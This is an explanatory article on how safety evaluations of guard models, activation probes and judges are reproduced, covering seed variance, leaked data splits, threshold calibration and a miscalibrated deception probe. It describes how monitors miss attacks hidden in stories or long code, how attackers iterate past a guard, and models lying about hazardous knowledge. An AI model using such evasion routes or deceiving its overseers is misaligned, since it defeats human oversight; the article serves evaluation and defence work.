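# Re-running safety evaluations of learned classifiers: what seed variance and reused data splits can and cannot show

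## What is being re-run when a safety evaluation is reproduced?

A safety evaluation of an AI system measures how often the system does something harmful, or how often a safeguard stops it. Many of these measurements use learned classifiers, which are programs that assign labels such as "harmful" or "safe". Developers fit these programs to labelled examples instead of writing the rules by hand. An outside team can check a published result by rerunning the evaluation on the same public data with different random choices, and by examining how the original team divided its data between training and testing. How much this check can show depends on which parts of the work the outside team repeats.

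Sometimes a safety evaluation tests the learned classifier itself. A guard model, for example, flags harmful prompts sent to a language model or harmful answers that come back. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe.

A probe is a classifier, much smaller than the language model it monitors, that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Because the model computes these anyway, running the probe takes very little extra compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their employer, Google DeepMind, has put misuse probes into the public versions of its Gemini model.

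A judge is a model that grades another model's answers, for example as refusal or compliance. Researchers use judges to avoid reading thousands of answers by hand. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. This matters because if the judge mistakes a refusal for compliance, the final score counts a failed attack as successful.

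### From prompts to a published score

Developers of a guard model start from a written policy on what counts as harmful, and then collect prompts. Qwen Team gathered over 1.19 million samples, some written by people and others generated by language models from example prompts and keywords. The team also paired unsafe prompts with harmless look-alikes, such as requests to make a bomb and to make a cake, so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Repeating this step would produce different prompts, because language models pick their words partly at random. The language model underneath the classifier may also have been trained on web text that included the public test prompts. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, count this among nine pitfalls of research on language models and security, and they found at least one of the nine in each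 of the 72 papers they reviewed.

Anyone who re-runs a safety test also reuses its labels. Qwen Team had several of its own language models vote on the labels, and the votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 against a human-labelled sample. (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were right; 1 is perfect.) That is good agreement, but some labels are still wrong, and others are matters of opinion. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a different guard model, attributes a substantial share of that model's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect test labels, though developers have an obvious interest in reading their model's errors that way.

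The developers then split the data. They fit the classifier on the training part, use the validation part to guide their choices, and compute the published score on the test part. A random split is one of many possible splits. A split can also leak, meaning that information about the test examples reaches the classifier or its designers before the test. If a prompt is in the training part and a light rewording of it is in the test part, the score partly measures memory. Comparing the texts across the parts will reveal the most obvious cases. When Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked a fifth of a test set into training, F1 rose by roughly 0.08 to 0.11. Kramár and colleagues let no prompt appear in more than one part, and drew their validation and test data from different distributions.

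When a classifier is trained, a random number generator sets its initial values and usually the order in which it sees the training examples. The seed is the number that starts the generator. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Replicability and Reproducibility of Deep Learning in Software Engineering*, argue that because of this randomness, an attempt to repeat a deep-learning result exactly will probably fail. Fixing the seed makes an exact repeat more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because different hardware can round the same arithmetic differently. Seed variance is the spread of results across runs that differ only in their seeds. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. If they had chosen by test data instead, the test score would have been picked for being the highest of the 100.

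A trained classifier usually produces a score, so someone has to choose a threshold above which it raises a flag. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a small guard for Bangla prompts, trained on 1,664 rows of data. Its developers picked a threshold of 0.43 on 348 development (validation) rows and kept a second threshold of 0.35 for deployments that need to catch more. The same classifier therefore has two catch rates, and a second team can't reproduce either without knowing the threshold. Choosing the threshold on test data is a form of leakage and an easy mistake to make. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found a mistake of this kind across three decades of malware detection.

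The public sets of harmful prompts usually used for testing are small, which limits the precision of the results. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically contain 100 to 500 items. In its example, if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. That interval does not account for randomness in the answers or mistakes by the judge.

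Even the reporting step can use test information. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. For the largest model, Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 out of 100 over seven English sets of test prompts, and discloses in its table that the average uses the better mode on each set. With either mode held fixed, the average is about 86, below the 87.0 of a rival called PolyGuard. Switching modes has some justification because the test sets follow different policies on what is harmful, but Qwen Team chose the mode for each set using the test scores, which a customer would not have when choosing. A re-run that selected modes the same way would give 90.0 again.

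### What the numbers measure

A guard model's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it passes as safe. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, a model with a high false-positive rate blocks a lot of legitimate use, while one with a high false-negative rate exposes users to unsafe content.

Accuracy combines the two into the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, which makes it a poor measure when harm is rare. If 50 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, a program that labels every prompt safe has an accuracy of 95%.

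The area under the ROC curve measures how well a classifier ranks items, without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items flagged as the threshold varies. The area beneath it equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an area of 0.83. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that even an area of 0.998 need not mean that a monitor identifies malicious content. The monitor may rank the items by a shortcut, a feature that happens to go with the label in one dataset.

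To deploy a classifier, however, an operator needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Most traffic is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more flags than staff can review. This is the reason for reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The threshold is set so that the classifier flags only a chosen share of harmless items, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful items it then catches. For example, if a guard model flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts and catches 620 of 1,000 harmful ones at the same threshold, its true-positive rate is 62% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Kramár and colleagues also gave priority to avoiding false positives when they chose their threshold, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

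Attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge marks as having produced the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it depends on the set of prompts, the settings of the target model, the judge, and the rule for counting successes. For example, an attack that works one time in ten has a success rate of 10% if the attacker gets a single try, but about 65% if the attacker gets ten independent tries and needs only one to work. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack against one model and got success rates from 71% to 85% by varying minor details of the set-up, all of which a competent researcher might choose.

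### Three ways to repeat a result

In a hypothetical example, a company reports that its guard model flagged 910 of 1,000 harmful prompts from a public test set, a true-positive rate of 91%. That figure is incomplete without a false-positive rate, since a program that flags everything would catch all 1,000. If the prompts are a random sample of some larger pool, the 95% interval for the true-positive rate on that pool runs from about 89% to 93%.

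A second team could do a re-run, which means executing the company's original code again on the original data. How much the team can re-run depends on what the company has released. If it has released only the finished model, the team can repeat the test and should get 910 or very close to it, but this doesn't show how much the result depends on chance in training. If it has also released the training data and training code, the team can retrain the guard model with new seeds and see how much the 91% varies.

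The team could instead rewrite the method from the company's description, without using the original code, and test it on the same 1,000 prompts. This re-implementation shows whether the result depended on an undocumented quirk of the original program. In a new-data replication, the team tests the same claim on harmful prompts it has collected itself.

The literature has other names for these, but papers define them differently. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers and sorted the meanings of "reproducibility" and related terms into eight topics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) used to call a result "replicated" when an independent group obtained it with the original authors' materials, and "reproduced" when the group built its own. In 2020 it swapped the two words to match usage in other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. The US National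 Academies tie reproducibility to the original data and code and replicability to new data, according to the survey *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023). Liu and colleagues reverse these two definitions. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) compare several such definitions in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* and conclude that they are incompatible. In one of them, a grid that Whitaker proposed in 2017, a result is "robust" if it survives a change of code.

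| Who defines it | Re-run | Re-implementation | New-data replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, since 2020 | reproduced | replicated | no separate term |
| US National Academies | reproducible | no separate term | replicable |
| Liu and colleagues | replicable | no separate term | reproducible |
| Whitaker's grid | reproducible | robust | replicable with the same code, generalisable with new code |

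The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. A developer who had read only Liu and colleagues would think this meant collecting new data. The plain terms in the table's top row avoid this confusion.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Other sources use "robust" differently from Whitaker. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) equates robustness with generalizability, meaning that a robust system keeps performing equally well when conditions change. The chapter covers deliberate attacks mainly under a separate heading, security and resilience. Beyer and colleagues, however, use "robust" for a model that stays safe under attack.

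Calling a guard model "robust" can mean that its score stays the same when a team re-runs the evaluation, that it does as well on new data, or that it holds up against an adversary trying to get past it. A single classifier can be robust in one of these senses and far less so in another. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe of a standard design on short prompts and, as with all their probes, picked the best of 100 seeds on validation data. It missed 10% of short cyberattack requests in the test set. It missed 88% when the requests sat inside very long prompts full of computer code, and 43% when another language model had rewritten the short requests as stories that hid their purpose. All three figures come from the same trained probe, so reproducing the 10% exactly would not have revealed the other two.

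The storytelling adversary was also fairly mild. It rewrote each request once, without feedback on what had worked, although Kramár and colleagues also tried a version with feedback and found it not significantly better. Real attackers can be more patient. Someone with access to the invented guard model could run the 1,000 public prompts through it, see which 90 get past, and write more like those. The 91% catch rate does not estimate how often the guard would catch these new prompts.

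## What does it show when a second team gets the same number?

Researchers in software engineering have recommended replication for more than three decades, but they still disagree about what a successful replication shows. Many of their experiments involve people. For example, a researcher might give tasks to pairs of programmers and to individuals to see whether pairs write better code. A second team has to recruit new participants because the original ones have already done the tasks. A guard model, by contrast, can process the same 1,000 prompts any number of times. This makes its results much easier to check, but a match on the same prompts is weaker evidence than a match on new ones.

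In an exact replication, the second team follows the original procedure as closely as it can, while in a conceptual replication it studies the same question with a different procedure. To replicate a guard model's evaluation exactly, the team might gather new prompts by the developer's recipe and label them by the developer's policy. For a conceptual replication, it might ask outside experts to write harmful requests and judge them by their own standards. Both use new data, so a re-run on the original prompts stays closer to the original study than either.

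When an exact replication fails, the result is easier to interpret because the second team changed little, which leaves few possible causes. A successful replication is more convincing if it is conceptual, meaning that the second team used different procedures. In 2008 Shull and colleagues wrote that if different procedures give the same result, researchers can have "a very high degree of confidence that the result is real". Shepperd (2018), in *Replication studies considered harmful*, quotes this as the majority view in software engineering and then argues against it.

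### Who repeats the study

An internal replication has at least one author in common with the original study, and an external replication has none. Shepperd, Counsell and Ajienka (2018), in *The role and value of replication in empirical software engineering results*, asked whether having an author in common affects the outcome. They searched for every refereed replication up to August 2017 on pair programming and on predicting how much work a software project will take. The second area is closer to guard-model testing because researchers fit prediction methods to data on some projects and test them on others.

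The search found 28 articles, which repeated 35 original studies and covered 75 research questions. The team roughly estimated that replications make up one in a hundred published experiments in both areas. For each question, the team recorded whether the replicating researchers thought they had confirmed the original result.

| | Confirmed | Contradicted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal replications | 44 | 8 | 5 |
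| External replications | 7 | 11 | 0 |

Overall, 68% of the verdicts were confirmations. Excluding undecided cases, 44 of 52 internal replications (85%) confirmed the original, compared with 7 of 18 external ones (39%). The odds of confirmation were 8.6 times as high for internal replications, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 29, because there were so few external cases. An earlier review of 15 replications found a similar pattern, with confirmations in seven of eight internal replications and one of seven external ones.

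Shepperd and colleagues offer two explanations. Researchers may be biased, perhaps unconsciously, towards confirming their own work. Or the original articles may leave out details that only insiders know, so that outsiders run a somewhat different experiment. The review can't separate the two. It also draws on a small community, in which one researcher took part in eight of the replications and another in six.

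Both explanations could apply to a safety evaluation. A company that re-runs the test of its own guard model is doing an internal check. An outside team that runs the company's code on the company's prompts avoids the first problem because it has no stake in the answer, and having the code deals with much of the second. But only the staff are independent, since the prompts, labels and split still come from the company, along with any mistakes in them.

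### How close is close enough?

A team needs a rule for how far the second number may differ from the first before it can say that a result has held up. *Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering* (2020) describes several. A team can check whether both studies reached statistical significance, whether their estimates are similar, whether their confidence intervals overlap, or whether the second estimate falls inside a prediction interval calculated from the first.

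Of the 28 articles that Shepperd and colleagues reviewed, 21 used significance tests. A result is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would rarely arise by chance when there is no real effect. Checking whether both results are significant is a bad way to compare two studies. Suppose that an effect is real and that each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, which is good by the standards of the field. The chance that exactly one study detects it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, so about a third of such pairs would seem to conflict even though nothing had gone wrong in either study.

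A prediction interval is the range in which the second result should fall a set share of the time, usually 95%, if the two studies sample the same population and differ only by chance. It is wider than a confidence interval because it allows for chance in both studies. A team can calculate the interval before collecting new data if it knows how large the second study will be and how much the original measurements varied.

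The rule used to judge replications can change whether most of them count as confirmations. When a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments, 36% of the replications counted as confirmations by the significance test. Shepperd and colleagues cite a later analysis of the same replications in which 77% of the replicated effects fell inside the 95% prediction interval.

Shepperd simulated 10,000 experiments on 30 units each, comparing two treatments with a small real difference between them, then paired the experiments as originals and replications. Both experiments found the difference in its true direction in only 62% of the pairs, a figure he regards as little comfort. When he added a few outliers to the data, it fell to 33%. The simulations included no measurement error or selective publication, so real experiments would probably do worse.

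He then calculated prediction intervals for three real replications, and all three counted as confirmations. One of them compared two ways of predicting how much work a software project will take. Shepperd and colleagues report that the original study, on 254 projects, found a gap of 43 percentage points between the two methods' average errors, while the replication, on 68 projects, found a gap of 27 points in the opposite direction. The original article had not reported how much its errors varied, so they worked backwards from the replication and got an interval from −99 to +45, which just includes the original result of +43. By this rule the two studies agree, even though they would lead a project manager to choose different methods.

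Shepperd concludes that almost every replication in the field confirms the original result and that most add very little. If a second study could find a large effect in either direction and still count as agreeing with the first, their agreement is very weak evidence. He recommends that researchers stop replicating small, noisy experiments one by one.

The argument depends on the size of the studies, though. Prediction intervals shrink as samples grow, so the interval for a guard model tested on thousands of prompts is much narrower than the interval for an experiment on 30 programmers. Many safety tests fall between these sizes. In the example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 attacks succeeded. A second sample of 150 attacks from the same source could give a success rate anywhere from 39% to 61% by chance alone, so it could make the model look clearly safer or less safe without contradicting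 the first result.

### Pooling the studies

Shepperd recommends meta-analysis, which combines the results of all the relevant studies into one estimate. He gives the example of two experiments on whether good design makes object-oriented software easier to understand. The first found a standardised difference (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 1.43, and the second found 1.09. Under the prediction-interval rule, any result from 0.05 to 2.76 would have confirmed the first, so we learn very little from the fact that the second did. Pooling them gives an estimate of 1.14 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.61, which is narrower than either study could provide alone.

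Shepperd acknowledges that meta-analysis can't repair badly run studies or recover unpublished ones. It also assumes that the studies are independent, which is why he advises against close replications. A re-run on the same data is the extreme case. Suppose someone pooled the 910 out of 1,000 harmful prompts that the company's guard model caught with the 910 from a re-run, as if they were 1,820 out of 2,000. The margin of error would appear to fall from about 1.8 percentage points to 1.3, even though the re-run tested no new prompts.

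Carver, Juristo and colleagues defend replication as a goal in itself. In *Replications of software engineering experiments*, they argue that an experiment needs repeating in different contexts, at different times and under different conditions before it can support general conclusions. Averaging results across contexts can hide differences between them. If a guard model catches 91% of English prompts and 60% of Bangla ones, the average is wrong for both languages.

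Shepperd's more recent work gives more weight to comparing individual studies. In *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering*, Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi (2026) still consider pooling the least problematic way to handle replications, but they argue that it does not show whether a particular replication agreed with the original. They recommend comparing the two results first and pooling them afterwards. Three of the ten recent replications they examined pooled the results without comparing them first.

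The ten studies, published from 2021 to 2025, also show how loosely researchers judge whether results agree. None used a prediction interval, and four gave no clear basis for their verdict. One, on gender bias in machine translation, reported a successful replication without stating what would have counted as a failure, and Destefanis and colleagues would reclassify it as inconclusive. Ten studies, coded by a single researcher, are too few to show how common these problems are.

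They mainly recommend setting the criteria before looking at the results. They take this from the psychologist Brian Nosek and his colleague Timothy Errington, who define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim. By this definition, a team that would explain away a mismatch as a difference in conditions isn't running a replication, because only a match could affect its opinion.

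### Fresh prompts and shared prompts

The hypothetical guard model caught 910 of 1,000 harmful prompts, or 91%. Suppose that a second team draws another 1,000 prompts from the same pool and runs the same trained model at the same threshold. If the true catch rate is about 91%, each result varies around it by chance, and 95% of the time the gap between the two results will be no more than

1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.025,

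or 2.5 percentage points. The second result should therefore fall between 88.5% and 93.5%. With only 200 fresh prompts, 1/200 replaces the second 1/1,000 and the margin grows to 4.3 points, so the range is 86.7% to 95.3%. With 20 prompts it would be nearly 13 points, and a guard that caught just 16 of the 20 would still pass, which is Shepperd's complaint exactly. At the other end, even a million fresh prompts could not bring the margin below about 1.8 points, because the original 91% is itself an estimate from 1,000 prompts.

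A result inside the range does not prove that the guard is as good as the company reported. Suppose its true catch rate on the pool is 88%, so it misses 12 harmful prompts in every 100 instead of 9. A test on 200 fresh prompts would still land inside the range about 70% of the time, and a test on 1,000 would do so about a third of the time. A team therefore needs a larger test to detect a three-point drop than to rule out a very large one, and it should decide which it wants to do before it starts.

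Now suppose the second team runs the same trained model on the same 1,000 prompts. Chance in the choice of prompts can no longer make the two counts differ, so the second count should be 910, give or take a prompt or two whose score crosses the threshold because of rounding. If the company happened to pick easy prompts, 30 of the labels are wrong, or some of the prompts leaked into training, the same problem affects both counts.

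A match on shared prompts is therefore weak evidence that the guard will do as well on new ones. Suppose leaked prompts have inflated the score, and the guard would catch only 80% of fresh prompts. The re-run would still give 910, just as it would if nothing had leaked and the 91% held up on new data, so the result can't help the team tell which is true. A test on 200 fresh prompts could help, because a guard with a true rate of 80% would reach the range around 91% less than one time in a hundred.

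A matching number still rules out a mistyped figure, a score from a different version of the model, and code that never produced the published number. These errors do happen, so a result that passes the check is a little more likely to be sound than one nobody has checked.

A mismatch on shared prompts is much more informative. Suppose the second team catches 890 prompts instead of 910, a gap of two percentage points. Sampling error could explain that gap on fresh prompts, because it falls within the 2.5-point margin. It can't explain the gap when both teams run the same trained model on the same prompts, so something must differ between their set-ups. One team may have used another threshold or a newer version of a software library, or cut long prompts short before passing them to the guard. The teams can't tell from the mismatch alone whose set-up is at fault, and it may well be the second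 team's. But they can find the cause by comparing their outputs prompt by prompt, which they couldn't do if they had used different prompts.

All of this assumes the second team has the trained model. If it has to retrain the guard with a new seed, the count will normally change somewhat, even on the same prompts.

### How often re-runs succeed

Liu and colleagues reviewed 93 deep-learning studies in software engineering from 2015 to 2019. Only 27 linked to their code and data, and three of those links were dead, which left 24 studies (25.8%) that a second team could try to re-run to compare numbers.

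Liu and colleagues then picked four models with working packages and trained and tested each one ten times with the original code and data. For two models, the published score was about 12% higher than the average of the ten runs. One of these, a code search tool, had a published score of 0.600, on a scale where 1 means the first result is always right. Its ten re-runs averaged 0.535, and the best reached 0.589. The other, which writes replies to app reviews, also had a published score above all ten re-runs. For the remaining two models, the published scores were only 1.3% and 0.1% above the average.

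A published score that beats all ten re-runs may well have been the best of several attempts, although a small difference in software could have the same effect. Each study's main claim was that its model outperformed the best earlier method, and this still held on the ten-run averages. But the code search tool's lead over its rival, which had scored 0.450, shrank by 43%, so the original paper was right that the tool was better but overstated how much better.

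Many studies of large language models have an additional problem because they depend on a model that a company owns and can change or withdraw. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, started with 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The team repeated each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. It partly reproduced two and could not reproduce the other three.

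The failure to run 13 of the studies is no evidence for or against their results. Most of the obstacles were mundane, such as missing files, bugs, and unrecorded library versions. In five of the 18 cases, OpenAI had withdrawn a model that the study needed. Angermeir and colleagues chose not to ask the original researchers for help because they wanted to stay independent, but asking might have made it possible to run some of these studies.

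The largest gap among the five came from a study of translating code between programming languages. The study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but in 15 re-runs the success rate was around 50% and never rose above 56%. Even a gap this large does not establish a fault, because the two teams may have tested different models. The original paper did not record which version of GPT-4 it used, so the second team had to choose one. It also had to rebuild the software environment. If the models differed, the gap could be real without either team having made a measurement error. A mismatch on shared data reveals a fault only if the second team knows that it has the same model.

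One of the partial successes, which used GPT-3.5 to find security flaws in code, has the opposite weakness. With one prompt design, the original paper reported a precision of 75.2%, meaning that about three quarters of the flagged programs really had a flaw. Over 30 re-runs, the precision ranged from 50% to 82%. The published figure counts as reproduced because it falls inside that range, but almost any other figure the paper might have reported would have counted too. Angermeir and colleagues advise caution about this success. Their other partial success, which concerned a program that sorts the messages in computer logs, is more convincing because 25 of 32 published scores fell within the range of the re-runs and most of the others were close to it.

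A wider survey suggests that these conferences are not unusual. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for seven kinds of obstacle to repeating the work. They found at least one in all but 13.3% of the papers. About 36% had restricted access or unclear licences, about 36% had missing or incomplete code, and 32% did not specify the versions of their models, data or software.

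This does not mean that only 13.3% of the results would reproduce, because Siddiq and colleagues inspected the papers and their code but did not set out to re-run the experiments. The obstacles they found also vary in severity. A missing licence makes it legally risky to reuse a program that may still run, whereas a missing script can prevent a re-run. Their survey shows how many papers make repetition harder than necessary, and the smaller study by Angermeir and colleagues reports what happened when researchers tried to repeat experiments.

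### What artifact badges certify

Many computing conferences try to improve this record by reviewing artifacts (the code, data and other materials that accompany a paper). A paper that passes gets a badge on its first page. Most of the software engineering conferences that award badges follow the ACM's scheme, whose badges differ a good deal in what they require.

The "Available" badge means the authors have put their materials in a public archive. The 2026 *Call for Artifacts* for SPLASH, a programming conference, states that a paper can receive the badge without anyone evaluating the materials, so an archive containing a broken program would qualify.

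For the "Functional" badge, reviewers check that the materials are documented, consistent, complete and possible to run, but they do not have to repeat the whole study. According to cTuning's reviewer guide for a 2024 conference, they usually ask the authors for a small sample dataset so they can check at least some of the results. The higher "Reusable" badge requires materials to be documented and organised well enough for other researchers to adapt them.

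Two further badges, "Results Reproduced" and "Results Replicated", require that someone else has obtained the main results. Under sysartifacts' *Badges* guidance, the other team must have used the authors' materials at least in part for "Results Reproduced", and must have worked without them for "Results Replicated". Even "Results Reproduced" is hard to award in machine learning. An earlier guide from cTuning warns reviewers that retraining a deep-learning model can take weeks or months, so some papers can't get the badge however good their materials are.

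If the company behind the hypothetical guard model earned a "Results Reproduced" badge, a customer would know that another team had run the test and obtained about 91%. That team could have used the company's own prompts and labels, so the badge would not show how well the guard performs on new prompts.

About a year after the reviews, Angermeir and colleagues tried the materials of papers with the "Reusable" badge and found that half did not meet the requirements. Some were incomplete, some did not work, and one lacked adequate instructions. Most authors had not changed their materials since the reviews, so either the reviewers had been too lenient or the surrounding software had changed. The team could not tell which.

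Siddiq and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in the 63 papers in their survey that had a badge. Half of the 34 from 2025 did not specify the exact versions of their software, data or models. Code without fixed versions can work during the review and break a few months later, when a fresh installation fetches a newer library. Even among the 17 papers from that year with all three of the "Available", "Functional" and "Reusable" badges, five had code that was missing, incomplete or impossible to run.

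## Can a result reproduce exactly and still be wrong?

A re-run repeats any mistake in the original code, so it can match a published number exactly even when that number is wrong. This would have happened with the deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which reads the activations of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports in an appendix that a re-implementation could match the original result only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the paper's method and the released code. Setting the threshold as the original paper describes lowered the catch rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

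### How the probe works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation from one layer by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. A token with activations h gets the score w·h + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b.

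To get labeled activations for training the probe, the researchers gave the model pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording. One instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". After each instruction, the researchers inserted the same factual statement as the model's reply, so the words of the reply couldn't show which instruction came before it. They then used logistic regression, a standard method, to find the weights that best separate the two sets of activations.

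The researchers also leave out the last five tokens of each statement. A sentence that begins "The blue whale is the" could still end in "largest" or "smallest", so it is not yet true or false. Natarajan and colleagues say this forces the probe to learn how the instruction changes the model's internal state, because the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true.

The training labels therefore record which instruction the model received, which is not quite the same as whether it lied. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that a probe of this design did worse than chance at separating true answers from false ones when both followed the same role-play instruction.

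Published descriptions of the probe also differ on which tokens it was trained on. Natarajan and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues describe training on all the tokens before the last five, while Cooney and colleagues describe training on only the five tokens just before the cut. Anyone who re-implements a method has to settle such differences, and the choice can change the result. This difference doesn't explain the fall from 96% to 73.2%, because only the threshold changed between those two figures.

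### 1% of what?

The probe scores every token in a new response and averages the scores into a single number. The researchers set a threshold for that number using the model's responses to Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions that give the model no reason to deceive anyone. Any Alpaca response above the threshold counts as a false alarm.

For a false-positive rate of 1%, the paper's method scores every token in every Alpaca response, averages the scores within each response, and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages. By construction, about 1% of the responses then score above the threshold.

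The released code left out the averaging when it set the threshold. It pooled the token scores from all the responses and took the 99th percentile, so about 1% of *tokens* scored above the threshold. But the probe still compared that threshold with each response's average score, and the share of responses whose average exceeds it isn't necessarily 1%.

The two thresholds can differ a lot when responses vary in length. Suppose there are 100 harmless responses. Ninety-eight have 500 tokens each, and their tokens all score between −0.1 and 0.1 and average about zero. The other two have 10 tokens each, and every token scores 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other.

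The paper's method ranks 100 averages, and the threshold has to fall just above 0.8 so that only one response exceeds it. The pooled method ranks 49,020 token scores, and the top 1% is about 490 of them. The two short responses supply only 20 of those. The rest must come from the long responses, so the threshold can't be higher than 0.1.

At the pooled threshold, the probe flags both short responses, and the real false-positive rate is 2%, twice what the researchers intended. The probe also catches more deception at this threshold, because a deceptive response with an average score of 0.5 is well above it but below the other threshold.

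This example only illustrates how the gap could arise. Cooney and colleagues do not explain why the pooled threshold gave a higher catch rate, and short responses may have had nothing to do with it. They remark that one might not have expected the difference to matter much.

The same mistake could also make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose every harmless response has 100 tokens, of which five score 0.9 and the rest score zero. Each response then averages 0.045, but the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens is 0.9, and at that threshold the probe would miss almost every harmful response.

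In the real case, the catch rate fell after the correction, so the pooled threshold must have been the lower of the two. The probe was therefore almost certainly flagging more than 1% of the Alpaca responses, although the appendix does not give the exact share. The probe did catch 96% of the deceptive responses at that threshold, but the claim that its false-positive rate was 1% is wrong.

Even 73.2% may be too high. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the original team chose which layer to read based on performance on role-playing data. If those same examples were in the test set, that choice biases both figures upward.

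### How the mistake came to light

Someone who ran the released code would have got 96%. Checking the area under the ROC curve, which involves no threshold, wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Cooney and colleagues found it because they reimplemented the calibration from the paper's description and got a different answer.

They also needed the original code. Without it, they would have had an unexplained gap of 23 percentage points, much like the one Angermeir and colleagues were left with in the code-translation study. The code let them recover the published figure by copying one step, the calibration, into their own program. This is strong evidence that the calibration caused the gap, because copying it would be unlikely to fix an unrelated bug in their own work. The case also suggests that a team should write its own version before studying the original program, since a team that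 copies the calibration from the start will see no mismatch to investigate.

Cooney and colleagues were introducing their own probe, so they had some interest in finding fault with an earlier one. But the earlier probe did slightly better when they tested both on prompted lies across a range of models. Its median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for the new probe.

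Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper says that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the share of deception caught. The original team does not seem to have published a reply to the calibration finding. Cooney and colleagues thank one of its members, Bilal Chughtai, for discussions and feedback, but we can't tell from this whether he agrees with them.

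### Why a small change in threshold matters so much

Results from other probes make a drop of 23 points less surprising. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification with a near-perfect area under the ROC curve of 0.979. The probe catches 56.8% of falsification cases at a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flags 1%. Many falsification cases evidently score just below the highest-scoring neutral turns, so a slightly lower threshold catches many more of them.

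A probe can even rank lies well and detect none of them. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested a closely related probe on 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, in nearly all of which the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. When the probe read layer 20, it ranked honest answers above lies. When it read the model's middle layer, it ranked the lies well but detected none of them at the threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca responses.

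Correct code doesn't guarantee a correct threshold, because the threshold is estimated from a limited number of harmless responses. Suppose a team sets it at the highest score among m harmless responses. The real false-positive rate will exceed 1% if none of the m comes from the highest-scoring 1% of all harmless responses, which has a probability of 0.99^m. With 100 responses, that probability is 37%, and getting it below 5% takes 299. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the general formula and shows that 59 responses are enough if the target false-positive rate is 5%.

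That paper also discusses which unit an operator should use when counting false alarms. A monitor may have many chances to raise an alarm while an AI agent works on one task, and a single false alarm can be enough to interrupt the task. If there are ten chances, each with an independent 5% probability of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. A threshold that is right for single responses can therefore be far too low for whole tasks, just as one that is right for tokens can be wrong for responses.

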